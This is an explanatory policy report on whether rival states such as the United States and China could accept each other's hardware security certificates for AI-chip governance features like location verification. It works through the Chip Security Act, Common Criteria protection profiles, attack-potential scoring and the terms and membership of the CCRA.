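# Mutual recognition of hardware security certification between rival states

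## What a certificate says, and what a rival state needs it to say

Hardware security certification gives people who cannot examine a chip themselves some assurance that it does what its maker promises. A laboratory first evaluates the product against written criteria. A responsible body, usually a government agency, then issues a certification, which is a formal statement that the laboratory did the work properly and the product met the criteria. US programmes call this step validation. Some governments agree to accept one another's certificates without repeating the work, an arrangement called mutual recognition. It has mostly developed between states on reasonably good terms, and rivals have less reason to trust each other's statements about a chip.

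Governments and researchers have proposed governance features for AI chips. These are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) that let an outside party check or limit what the owner does with the chip. They might report a chip's location, cap what it can do, or prove what it has run. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development and relied on these features to check compliance, each would have to believe that the features in the other's chips work and have no hidden functions. Someone would have to examine the chips and vouch for them in a form the other side accepts.

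### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification is among the simplest governance features to describe, and the closest to becoming law. It applies to AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation for training and running AI models. The accelerator contains a root of trust, a small component that holds secret keys and checks the firmware at start-up. The maker gives each root of trust its own private key, which should never leave the chip, and records the matching public key.

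A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The root of trust signs the number and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record a reply and reuse it later.

The delay then bounds the distance. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers after t milliseconds is at most 150 × t km away. (Light is slower in optical fibre, so the realistic figure is nearer 100 × t.) A chip that answers a Singapore landmark in 4 milliseconds is therefore within 600 km of it. Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. The delay also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each extra millisecond loosens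 the bound by 150 km. Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby. Forwarding the message through a decoy computer in Singapore only adds delay. But the method actually locates the key, which may not be in the chip. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, or kept a copy when the maker created it, can load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer on time for years. The landmark's operator could also lie about the timing, and a chip's failure to reply proves nothing either way. The statement "this chip is in Singapore" thus rests largely on a claim about how hard it is to extract the key, which is the sort of claim a certificate can support.

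### The demand from export control

Pressure for this feature currently comes from export enforcement. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have continued to evade the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators happened to uncover. Enforcement is difficult partly because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales.

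The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, is the main legislative response. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

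Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main clauses of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. By the same deadline, it must issue a rule requiring reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Evidence that someone has tried to disable or spoof the mechanism must also be reported. Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more in which it may choose to require them.

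The Act's definition of a mechanism has loosened over time. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 specified one "that permits location verification". The committee's text of March 2026 instead specifies "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as does an amendment to the defence bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June. The definition now covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce chooses among these options, so it could in principle carry out the Act without a governance feature in any chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and that an owner with warning can move the evidence. Rehman also regrets that the Act allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported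 chip is and who uses it, since a later treaty could draw on such a record.

As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Negotiators planned to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, but had not yet released that bill's final text. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip-export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. The article also describes the Chip Security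 Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the choice of methods seems to have survived the negotiations. An advocate of AI safety rules, interviewed on 3 December for Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), was more cautious and put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

Industry opposed the bill, though apparently not because its tracking requirements were infeasible. Newsroom America relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster they were technically feasible. Faisal also reports that at the end of November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. In July, Beijing had denounced the plan to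 put the three measures into the defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The fullest recent assessment of location verification is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed messages of the kind described above currently meet all four criteria. Satellite positioning, inferring location from the networks a chip connects to, inventory software, video inspections and posting chips back for inspection all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. *Tracking AI Chips* also compares costs across more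 than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them.

CSET nevertheless concludes only that location verification would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also warns that "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. Those benefits may be enough for export control, which aims to catch and deter some smuggling, but a state that has given something up under an agreement would probably want more than leads.

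CSET recommends that a third party run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) certify this third party. This is sensible for US export control, but it means that a US agency decides which methods are secure and who is fit to operate them. A Chinese ministry has no role in the arrangement and no particular reason to trust its results. A US agency would be in the same position with a Chinese scheme covering Chinese chips.

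### Who trusts whom

Any certificate depends on a chain of people who did not all check the same thing. The table traces that chain from the written criteria to a foreign government's acceptance.

| Link | Who does the work | Who relies on it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A standards body, government or industry group writes down what the product must do and resist | Everyone further along relies on the writers to have asked for the right things |
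| Evaluation | A laboratory, which the maker usually chooses and pays, examines the product | The certification body relies on the laboratory to report what it found; the laboratory relies on the maker for true designs and genuine samples |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent and impartial | The certification body relies on this check, since it cannot watch every test |
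| Certification | The certification body reviews the laboratory's report | Buyers rely on it to turn down poor work, including work on its own country's products |
| Certificate | The certification body publishes the product's name, version and the criteria it met | Buyers rely on the maker to deliver the same product |
| Recognition | Another state accepts the certificate | That state's buyers rely on the foreign certification body and on everyone behind it |

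Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, broadly follows this pattern, and other schemes shorten or rearrange it. The state asked to recognise a certificate sees the least, typically just the certificate and a public summary, while the detailed findings stay with the maker, the laboratory and the certification body. If it recognises the certificate, it accepts all the earlier judgements, including those of people it has never dealt with.

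A certificate also covers less than its readers may suppose. One for the accelerator's root of trust might state that a particular version, in a particular configuration, resisted attempts by an attacker of a given skill to extract its keys. It would not cover the rest of the accelerator, later firmware, or the landmark servers. These limits are not defects, because a laboratory can only examine a specific object against specific criteria. Somebody else has to work out whether the result supports the conclusion that the chip is in Singapore.

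### The ordinary buyer and the treaty partner

The certification system developed around buyers such as a bank that needs a device to guard its encryption keys. The bank fears thieves and hackers. It owns the device, keeps it in a locked room and wants it to work. The maker wants the bank's business, and the certifying government is usually the bank's own or a friendly one, so everyone named on the certificate is more or less on the buyer's side.

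A treaty partner has to worry about those same people, starting with the chip's owner. In location verification, the owner holds the chip and is therefore best placed to attack it. The owner may have years, a well-equipped laboratory and a government's help to extract the key, and the locked room now protects the owner during the attack.

The chip's maker is a risk because it creates the keys and could keep copies, or could build in an undocumented command. It is also subject to its home country's laws. The certifying government may know of a weakness and certify the chip anyway, because the weakness helps its own companies evade the agreement or its intelligence service eavesdrop.

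These fears combine differently depending on who designed the chips. If American-designed accelerators sit in a Chinese data centre, the United States worries mainly about the owner. China worries about the maker and about Washington, and may suspect that a location feature is also a way to spy or to switch the chips off. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors. If the accelerators are Chinese-designed and sit in China, then from Washington's point of view the owner, the maker and the certifying government may all be working together, so a certificate that passes between them gives Washington little information. Some researchers propose avoiding this problem by having both sides build or check the chips jointly.

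The state that receives the location reports needs to know that they are true, while the state that hosts the chips needs to know that the feature does nothing beyond reporting location. These two claims require different evidence.

### Five questions for any scheme

Whether a certification scheme could serve such an agreement turns on five questions.

1. Did the evaluation test the property the agreement relies on, with the owner as the attacker? Sound encryption is not the same property as a true location report. The test would have to include someone who opens the package, probes the circuits, tampers with the power supply and takes as long as they like.

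2. Did it look for hidden functions? Checking that a documented function works is a bounded task. Showing that a chip with billions of transistors has no undocumented one is much harder, and an evaluation may not attempt it unless the criteria say so.

3. Does the installed chip match the one examined? A laboratory sees a few samples, which the maker has often supplied, while a large data centre holds tens of thousands of chips. A factory can alter a design between the sample and the shipment, and a firmware update can change the chip's behaviour overnight.

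4. Can the rival choose or replace the examiner? A laboratory can be perfectly competent and still depend on the maker for its fees and on the local government for its licence. A state that may only accept or refuse the result is in a weaker position than one that can send its own engineers or insist on a different laboratory.

5. Can the rival see the evidence and repeat the work? With the design files, the test reports and some chips picked at random, it could check the result for itself and would not need to trust the examiner very far. But makers guard those files as trade secrets, and there is a security objection too: the details that would let a rival confirm that a key is hard to extract might also help it to extract one.

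## How a Common Criteria protection profile could cover a governance feature

Common Criteria supplies a catalogue of possible security requirements and a method for checking them. Buyers, makers and governments choose which requirements apply to each class of product, such as secure chips, and record them in a protection profile. A group that wanted certificates for location verification could therefore write a profile for it without changing the standard, although a laboratory could check some of the profile's claims much better than others.

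### From a list of threats to a certificate

A protection profile first defines the boundary of the target of evaluation, and the certificate covers nothing outside it. For location verification, the target might be the root of trust alone.

The profile's writers then list threats, such as a thief who probes a stolen device for its keys, and assumptions, such as the honesty of administrators. The laboratory tests the product against the threats but takes the assumptions as given. Writers can therefore remove a danger from the evaluation by assuming it will not arise, so a reader worried about an unusual threat should read the assumptions first.

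Next come the security objectives, which set out in general terms who deals with each threat. For example, the product has to keep its key secret, while the owner has to keep the server room locked. Functional requirements then state the product's share exactly, using sentences from the standard's catalogue, each with a code and some blanks to fill in. FPT_PHP.3, for instance, requires a product to resist a stated kind of physical attack on a stated part by responding automatically, so that its other security requirements still hold. If the catalogue has nothing suitable, the profile's writers can write a new requirement, which they usually mark with the suffix _EXT.

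Assurance requirements specify which design documents the maker must give the laboratory, whether the laboratory inspects the factory, and how hard it must try to break the product.

A maker who wants a certificate then writes a security target, which applies the profile to one version of one product and fills in any remaining blanks. The laboratory checks this document, studies the design evidence, tests the functions and looks for ways to attack them. Much of the testing is mechanical. For example, the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) from NIAP, the US certification body for Common Criteria, describes how to check that a product rejects faulty public keys. The evaluator generates 12 key pairs, alters four of the public keys so that they are out of range and four more so that they are not on the right mathematical curve, and leaves the last four unchanged.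 The product should reject the eight altered keys and accept the other four. The certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

### Thoroughness and resistance to attack

The standard bundles assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each includes a minimum resistance to attack.

| EAL | Official name | Attacker the product must resist |
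|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Basic (the laboratory only surveys publicly known weaknesses) |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

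An EAL mainly describes how much evidence the laboratory examined, so a product can earn a high EAL for meeting undemanding requirements. At EAL1 the laboratory works from the manuals, a basic description of the interfaces and the product itself. From EAL4 the maker must also provide the source code or hardware design of the security functions, and the laboratory checks a sample of it. At EAL6 and EAL7 the maker must account for all of that code or design.

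Resistance to attack is rated on a separate scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, and a profile can raise this level without raising its other assurance requirements. Smart-card chips commonly combine EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. Eurosmart (2026), the trade association behind the main profile for these chips, announced that Germany's certification body had certified an updated version. The draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (iTeh Standards, 2026) also targets AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

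Laboratories score each attack on a smart card, giving points for the effort of finding it and for the effort of repeating it on another chip with the first attacker's instructions. The method comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance that European certification bodies share. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) brings the method into the European Union's certification scheme.

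| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals at the maker) | 0 to 5 |
| Access to chips | 0 (fewer than 10) to 3 (more than 100) | 0 to 6 |
| Equipment | 0 (none) to 7 (several kinds of very specialised machine) | 0 to 8 |

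A sixth factor can add as many as 9 points if the attack needed special test samples, such as chips that let the laboratory run its own code. The laboratory then totals the points for the easiest attack that works. A product with 15 points or fewer gets no rating. A product with 16 to 20 points resists attackers of Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The maker may dispute the score before certification, and the certification body settles any disagreement.

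Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker extracting an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. Finding the attack takes less than a month (3 points), an expert (5), closely guarded design information (6), fewer than ten chips (0) and specialised equipment (3), for a subtotal of 17. Repeating it takes less than a day (3), a proficient operator (2), no further secret information (0), few chips (0) and the same equipment (4), for a subtotal of 9. The total is 26, so under the current thresholds the chip would pass AVA_VAN.4 and fail AVA_VAN.5.

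Six of those 26 points depend on the secrecy of the design. A rival state that had received the design files would need no effort to obtain them, so against that rival the chip would score 20, which is only Basic. The Joint Interpretation Library avoids this problem by not counting disclosure to laboratories and certification bodies, but it does so within a system whose members all trust each other, and rivals do not. A profile for use between rivals should probably give no points for secrecy. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, from a project that develops open-source firmware for roots of trust, offers some precedent. It uses the smart-card scale and treats everything about its design as public except the signing keys.

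The High rating is also less demanding than it sounds. Suppose experts from several fields need just over a month (5 points for time, 7 for expertise) and a machine costing more than €200,000 (5) to extract the first location key, using public information and a handful of chips. Suppose one expert (4) with the same machine (6) then needs three days (4) for each further chip. The total is 31, so the chip resists attackers of High potential, the best result on the scale. A state laboratory could easily afford this attack, but extracting the keys from 10,000 such chips would take about eight years with ten machines running constantly. If the maker had put the same key in every chip, repeating the attack would earn no points and the total would fall to 17. Negotiators worried about large-scale cheating should therefore consider how hard the attack is to repeat as well as the total.

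Two other features of the scale fit criminal attackers better than state attackers. Evaluators treat an attack as impractical, and so rate the chip High against it, if finding the attack uses up too many chips. The cut-off for a product made in the millions is 2,000 chips, which the owner of a very large data centre might be willing to sacrifice. The guidance also allows about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, while a state could keep trying for years.

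It is also unclear whether a scale designed for smart cards suits an AI accelerator. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes that remote attacks on connected devices usually matter much more than physical ones, and that makers can patch such devices regularly. But an owner who wants to fake a chip's location has physical access to it, so the smart-card scale may fit well in this respect. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) offers an alternative for equipment in protective enclosures, which is more like a server than a smart card is.

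### The Dedicated Security Component profile

The closest existing profile for a root of trust is the DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025). The DSC-iTC is an international technical community, a working group that drafts profiles for several governments to use. Google, Samsung, the testing companies atsec and DNV GL, and the US and British certification bodies contributed directly. Version 2.1 (November 2025) mainly added cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

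A dedicated security component is a combination of hardware and firmware inside a larger device that stores and uses keys out of reach of the main operating system. The secure enclave in a phone is a typical example. A maker can have the component evaluated once and reuse the evidence for every device that contains an identical one, which would suit a root of trust used in several accelerator models.

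Under the profile, each component should have one root of trust, made up of a processor, firmware and some pre-installed secrets, including a unique identity tied to the hardware. Either nobody can change the root of trust's data, or only a single identifiable owner can. The root of trust must protect stored keys and check that users are authorized to use them. The component must also block access to debug modes, test itself at start-up and, if its firmware can be updated, reject older or inauthentic versions. The function most like a location report, signing statements about the component's own state, is optional.

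The profile's treatment of physical attack is weaker than its list of threats suggests. The list includes people who probe the circuits, manipulate them or inject faults, but the matching version of FPT_PHP.3 covers only faults from extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages. The profile requires vulnerability analysis only at level AVA_VAN.1, in which the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses in similar products and tests those that seem relevant. If exploiting a weakness would take expert skill and an electron microscope, the laboratory writes a justification for not testing it. The maker does not have to hand over its circuit design, and the laboratory does not examine how the maker develops its products.

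These choices follow from the assumptions. The DSC-iTC states that the "device owner is not seen as an attacker". The owner must keep attackers from getting long, unsupervised physical access, and must promptly cancel the device's credentials if it is lost or stolen. The DSC-iTC also assumes that the maker supplies a root of trust without intentionally malicious capabilities. These assumptions are reasonable for a phone, whose owner wants to keep thieves out, but between rival states the owner is the main suspect and would want stolen credentials to keep working.

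A maker could not fix this by claiming more in its security target. The profile requires exact conformance, which means a product must meet the mandatory requirements and may add only those the profile lists as optional. A location feature would need a new profile, or an extension that the technical community had agreed to.

### Whole computers and AI accelerators

NIAP's profile for general-purpose computing platforms, version 2.0 of April 2026, has a much wider boundary. It covers the hardware and firmware of servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets, and lists graphics processors among the possible components. It excludes operating systems and applications. It is mainly meant to prevent anyone from running altered firmware, and its stricter version for servers adds protection against physical tampering. If a server component has already been evaluated under the Dedicated Security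 Component profile, the laboratory may leave it out of the server's evaluation.

The wider boundary still leaves out the rival's concerns. In its profile, NIAP assumes that administrators are trustworthy and does not expect the platform to withstand one who is actively trying to defeat its security. It also assumes that developers are honest and the supply chain is uncompromised. It takes roots of trust to be free of malicious capabilities "as their integrity cannot be verified", but a treaty partner would want somebody to check that integrity.

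It is unclear whether anyone has written or is drafting a profile specifically for AI accelerators. Under the two profiles above, an accelerator maker could seek a certificate for the accelerator's root of trust, and a server maker could seek one for the whole machine. Both certificates would help an honest owner, but neither profile includes a requirement about the accelerator's location.

### A draft profile for location verification

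A new profile could keep the root of trust as the core of its target of evaluation. The target should also include the firmware that answers challenges and the connection between the root of trust and the accelerator's computing circuits, because the location method finds the root of trust's key, but the agreement is about the computing. The landmark servers, the network and the register of public keys would stay outside the target. Objectives for the environment would require that each landmark be where its operator claims, keep accurate time and send an unpredictable number, and that nobody add false keys to the register.

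The owner is the attacker in each of the following threats. "Catalogue" means the standard's own list of functional requirements.

| What the owner tries | Requirements from the catalogue | Requirements to write |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts the private key and loads it into a computer elsewhere | FCS_CKM.1 (generate keys properly), FDP_SDC.2 (keep stored data confidential), FPT_PHP.3 (resist physical attack), FPT_FLS.1 (stay secure when faults occur) | None |
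| Loads altered or outdated firmware, or reopens a factory test mode, to get at the key | FCS_COP.1 (verify the maker's signature), FPT_RPL.1 (detect old versions), FMT_LIM.1 and FMT_LIM.2 (limit what test functions can do and who can reach them) | None |
| Removes the root of trust, sends it to an approved country and uses the accelerator without it | FPT_PHP.3, in part | The accelerator works only with its original root of trust attached |
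| Speeds up the root of trust so that it seems closer than it is | FPT_FLS.1, in part | Signing never takes less than a stated time |

FCS_COP.1 would also specify the signature on each reply, and FDP_DAU.1, which requires evidence that data are valid, would require the chip to supply that signature. The catalogue's replay requirement is useful against old firmware, but the landmark must still ensure that location reports are fresh.

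The third threat depends on how the maker builds the accelerator. If the root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, a technician could remove it with ordinary tools. If it is on the same piece of silicon as the computing circuits, separating the two is practically impossible, but the owner might still cut the connection that stops the accelerator from working without the root of trust. The laboratory would have to try both attacks.

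The fourth threat arises because signing takes time. If a reply arrives after T milliseconds and the landmark knows that signing takes at least s milliseconds, it can calculate that the chip is no more than 150 × (T − s) km away. With T = 9 and s = 5, the limit is 600 km. An owner who runs the chip faster, so that it signs in 4 milliseconds, could move it to 750 km and still answer in 9. The landmark could avoid this by never subtracting the signing time, but its limit would then be 1,350 km. A requirement in the usual form might read:

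*The root of trust shall take at least [assignment: time] to sign a challenge, at every clock speed and supply voltage at which it can produce a valid signature.*

A laboratory could test this by raising the clock speed and varying the voltage until the signatures fail, and recording the fastest valid one.

For assurance, the profile would need AVA_VAN.5 with no points for keeping the design secret, and probably a separate minimum for the effort needed to repeat an attack. EAL4 would give the laboratory access to the design of the root of trust. The root of trust is small, so the profile could reasonably require the complete accounting found in EAL6.

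### Claims that fit the format and claims that do not

Resistance to key extraction, rejection of old firmware and a minimum signing time all fit the format well, because the laboratory can test each one and record the result. Another laboratory with the same samples and design files could repeat the tests.

The claim that the maker kept no copy of the key is harder to verify. Ideally, the chip generates its own key and offers no way to read it out, which a laboratory can check by examining the design. But a random number generator can pass every statistical test and still be predictable to its maker, who could then work out the keys. Some makers instead load keys into the chip at the factory, as the Dedicated Security Component profile permits. A laboratory can inspect the factory, but the claim still depends on what the staff do after the inspectors leave.

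"Contains no hidden function" fits worst. The catalogue has a similar requirement, FDP_IFF.5, that no illicit flow of information gets round the product's controls. But it is hard to produce evidence that a chip has no hidden function, because functional tests start from the interfaces that the maker has described. If a single 256-bit number makes the chip shut down, a tester who does not know the number has essentially no chance of finding it by trial, since there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

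Reading the whole design is more promising. Experts could plausibly account for every circuit in a small root of trust, but probably not in a whole accelerator. Even then, they would have studied the design files, not the chips the factory made. A hidden function may also look like an ordinary mistake. Experts who find a missing check in the firmware can report the weakness, but they may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

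The profile could make the narrower claim that the root of trust answers only correctly formed challenges and that its answers contain only a signature. The state hosting the chips could enforce part of this with a gateway of its own design that blocks everything else. A signature can still carry hidden data, because many signature methods use a random value, and the chip could pick one that encodes a few extra bits. PKCS #1 v1.5, an older form of RSA signature that the DSC-iTC allows, normally permits only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room for hidden data. The chip could also signal through tiny variations in its timing. The gateway could prevent this by holding every reply until a fixed moment, but this would loosen the distance limit.

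Hidden commands sent to the chip need a different remedy. A landmark's challenge is supposed to be random, so the gateway could not detect one that contained a hidden shutdown command. But it could scramble each challenge with its own random number before passing it on, then send that number to the landmark with the reply so that the landmark could still check the signature. Scrambling would not stop a command that arrived in a firmware update or in ordinary computing work, or a counter inside the chip that switched it off on a set date.

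## What the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement obliges states to accept

A laboratory's finding that a chip meets a location-verification profile does not by itself oblige any foreign government to accept it. For Common Criteria certificates, acceptance abroad depends mainly on the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), in which 36 governments undertake to recognise one another's certificates within set limits. China is not one of them, and the limits are well below the level of attack resistance that a location feature would need.

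### The terms of the 2014 text

Twenty-six governments ratified the arrangement's current text on 8 September 2014, according to *News and Events* on the Common Criteria Portal, the arrangement's official website. It replaced a version from May 2000, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Some members run a certification body and issue certificates. The rest, called consuming members, only recognise certificates issued by others.

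Under Article 2, when a product meets a collaborative protection profile, members recognise the profile's assurance requirements, which can come from any level up to EAL4. An international technical community writes each such profile, and the CCRA's Management Committee endorses it. For every other product, members recognise only EAL1 and EAL2. In both cases they also recognise flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), which covers how the maker handles reports of security flaws and sends out fixes.

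The arrangement does not oblige members to recognise AVA_VAN.5, the level of attack resistance that a location-verification profile would need. EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, so a profile that demanded AVA_VAN.5 apparently could not qualify as a collaborative one. Other members would then have to recognise its certificates only up to EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2. They would only have to accept that the chip resists an attacker of Basic potential, even if the laboratory had shown that it resists a much stronger one.

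Members can also decline to recognise a certificate that Article 2 covers. Article 3 excuses them if recognition would conflict with national, international or European law, and a member can widen this exception by passing a law. Article 3 also excuses them where the product would protect classified information, though only for that use. Article 11 lets a member withhold recognition if it cannot settle a disagreement with another member, and Article 16 lets any member leave.

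Under Article 18, the CCRA has no binding legal force, although Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) calls it a "foundational international treaty". No member can therefore take another to court for ignoring a certificate. Members comply largely because it saves money. atsec (2012) pointed out that a maker can spread the cost of a recognised evaluation over buyers in many countries, while a customer who wants an evaluation outside the arrangement must pay all of it. This incentive would be much weaker in an AI agreement, where a state might gain far more by cheating than by saving laboratory fees.

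Changing the terms would be slow because Article 14 requires every member to agree to an amendment. Article 9 also requires every member to agree before a new one can join. But the preamble leaves governments free to make separate bilateral or multilateral agreements, for example for sensitive government systems. Two rivals could therefore use the same standard and laboratories on their own terms, without the other members' consent.

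### Why the general ceiling fell from EAL4 to EAL2

Under the 2000 version, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for any product. The Management Committee agreed on a new direction in Paris in September 2012. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that all the nations supported collaborative profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for everything else. By July 2014 all 26 members had nevertheless confirmed that they would sign the new version.

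The official aim was to make certified products generally more secure without raising their cost or delaying their release. The committee also wanted results that were comparable and reproducible. Previously, a maker could write its own security target, and the laboratory used its own judgement in testing the product. Two EAL4 certificates might therefore reflect quite different work, particularly if one was for a smart card and the other for an operating system. A collaborative profile reduces these differences by fixing the requirements and tests for one class of product.

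Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, wrote more bluntly in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some countries had apparently decided they could no longer trust other countries' certificates at the higher levels. He also doubted the remedy, arguing that products differ too much, even within a category, for any checklist to cover them. He thought laboratories should use their expertise and write down their reasoning so that others could challenge it. A reader replied that the real problem was the time and cost of evaluations, which led laboratories to evaluate products that nobody sold any more.

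Distrust and delay may both have contributed. The distrust is more worrying for an AI agreement because many of these governments were close allies, and if they could not rely on each other's EAL4 certificates, rivals probably could not either.

Krummeck's objection also matters for location verification. Measuring how fast a chip can sign a challenge is close to a checklist task, and two laboratories should get the same answer. Extracting a key depends on the testers' skill, so a failed attempt may only mean that they were not good enough. Detailed test instructions would make the speed measurement easier for a foreign government to accept, but would help much less with the key extraction result.

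### Members and absentees

Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* divides the 36 members equally between the two roles.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Issue and recognise certificates | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, United States |
| Only recognise certificates | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

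Neither China nor Russia is a member of the arrangement, and it is unclear whether either has ever applied. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member either. A Chinese application would need the consent of the United States, India and Japan, among others, and a Russian one would need that of Ukraine, which joined in June 2025.

China is not a member of the CCRA, so it has no agreement under the arrangement with the United States or any other member to recognise each other's certificates. China could choose to rely on a member's certificate anyway, but it has no seat on the committees that endorse profiles and audit certification bodies.

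### Rivals in the same arrangement

India and Pakistan both signed the 2014 text. India had become an issuing member in 2013, and the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *International Partners* page states that all signatories recognise the certificates of issuing members. Pakistan's Ministry of Defence, which represents the country in the CCRA, has therefore committed to recognising certificates from a scheme run by an Indian ministry. India now also chairs the board that develops the standard. Onmanorama reports that a CCRA meeting in Tokyo confirmed the appointment in April 2026.

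Other members have difficult relations too. Greece, represented by its National Intelligence Service, has undertaken to recognise Turkish certificates. Cyprus joined in July 2025, as its Digital Security Authority announced, although Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus as a state. Under Article 9, Cyprus needed Turkey's consent to join.

Rival states can adopt the same criteria, sign the same arrangement and sit on the same committees, but in each of these cases recognition runs in only one direction. Pakistan, Greece and Cyprus issue no certificates, so India has never had to accept a Pakistani one and Turkey has never had to accept a Greek or Cypriot one. It is also unclear whether any Pakistani agency has ever relied on an Indian certificate.

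Pakistan is introducing its own requirements. From June 2028, it will ban making, storing or selling any product claimed to have cryptographic or cybersecurity functions unless the product complies with the Pakistan Security Standards, according to Business Recorder's *Public, private sector entities*. These standards follow Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Pakistan Today's *Pakistan makes adoption of national cybersecurity standards mandatory for all sectors* (2025) reports that the defence sector had to comply by 2025. Article 3's exception for national law would presumably allow Pakistan to refuse an Indian-certified firewall that did not comply.

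The stakes are also lower under the Arrangement, because a government that distrusts a certified firewall can buy a different one, whereas a party to an AI agreement cannot choose which chips its rival uses.

Rivals may learn more from how the CCRA admits new issuers. Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA* reports that the Indian and Malaysian certification bodies audited the Qatari scheme before members accepted Qatar as an issuer in March 2023. The other members therefore had a report from two foreign agencies on how the Qatari body worked. China and the United States could in principle audit each other's certification bodies this way. An audit can establish that a body has competent staff and follows its procedures, but it is much less likely to reveal that the body's government has told it to overlook a weakness in a particular chip.

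### Members that stopped issuing certificates

On 1 October 2019 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced that it had stopped issuing certificates. It argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, which also depends on how organisations design their systems and how quickly they respond to threats. British buyers and makers had also shown little demand for certificates. The UK still recognises other members' certificates and helps write collaborative profiles. A separate British centre went on examining Huawei's equipment in much greater depth than certification had involved.

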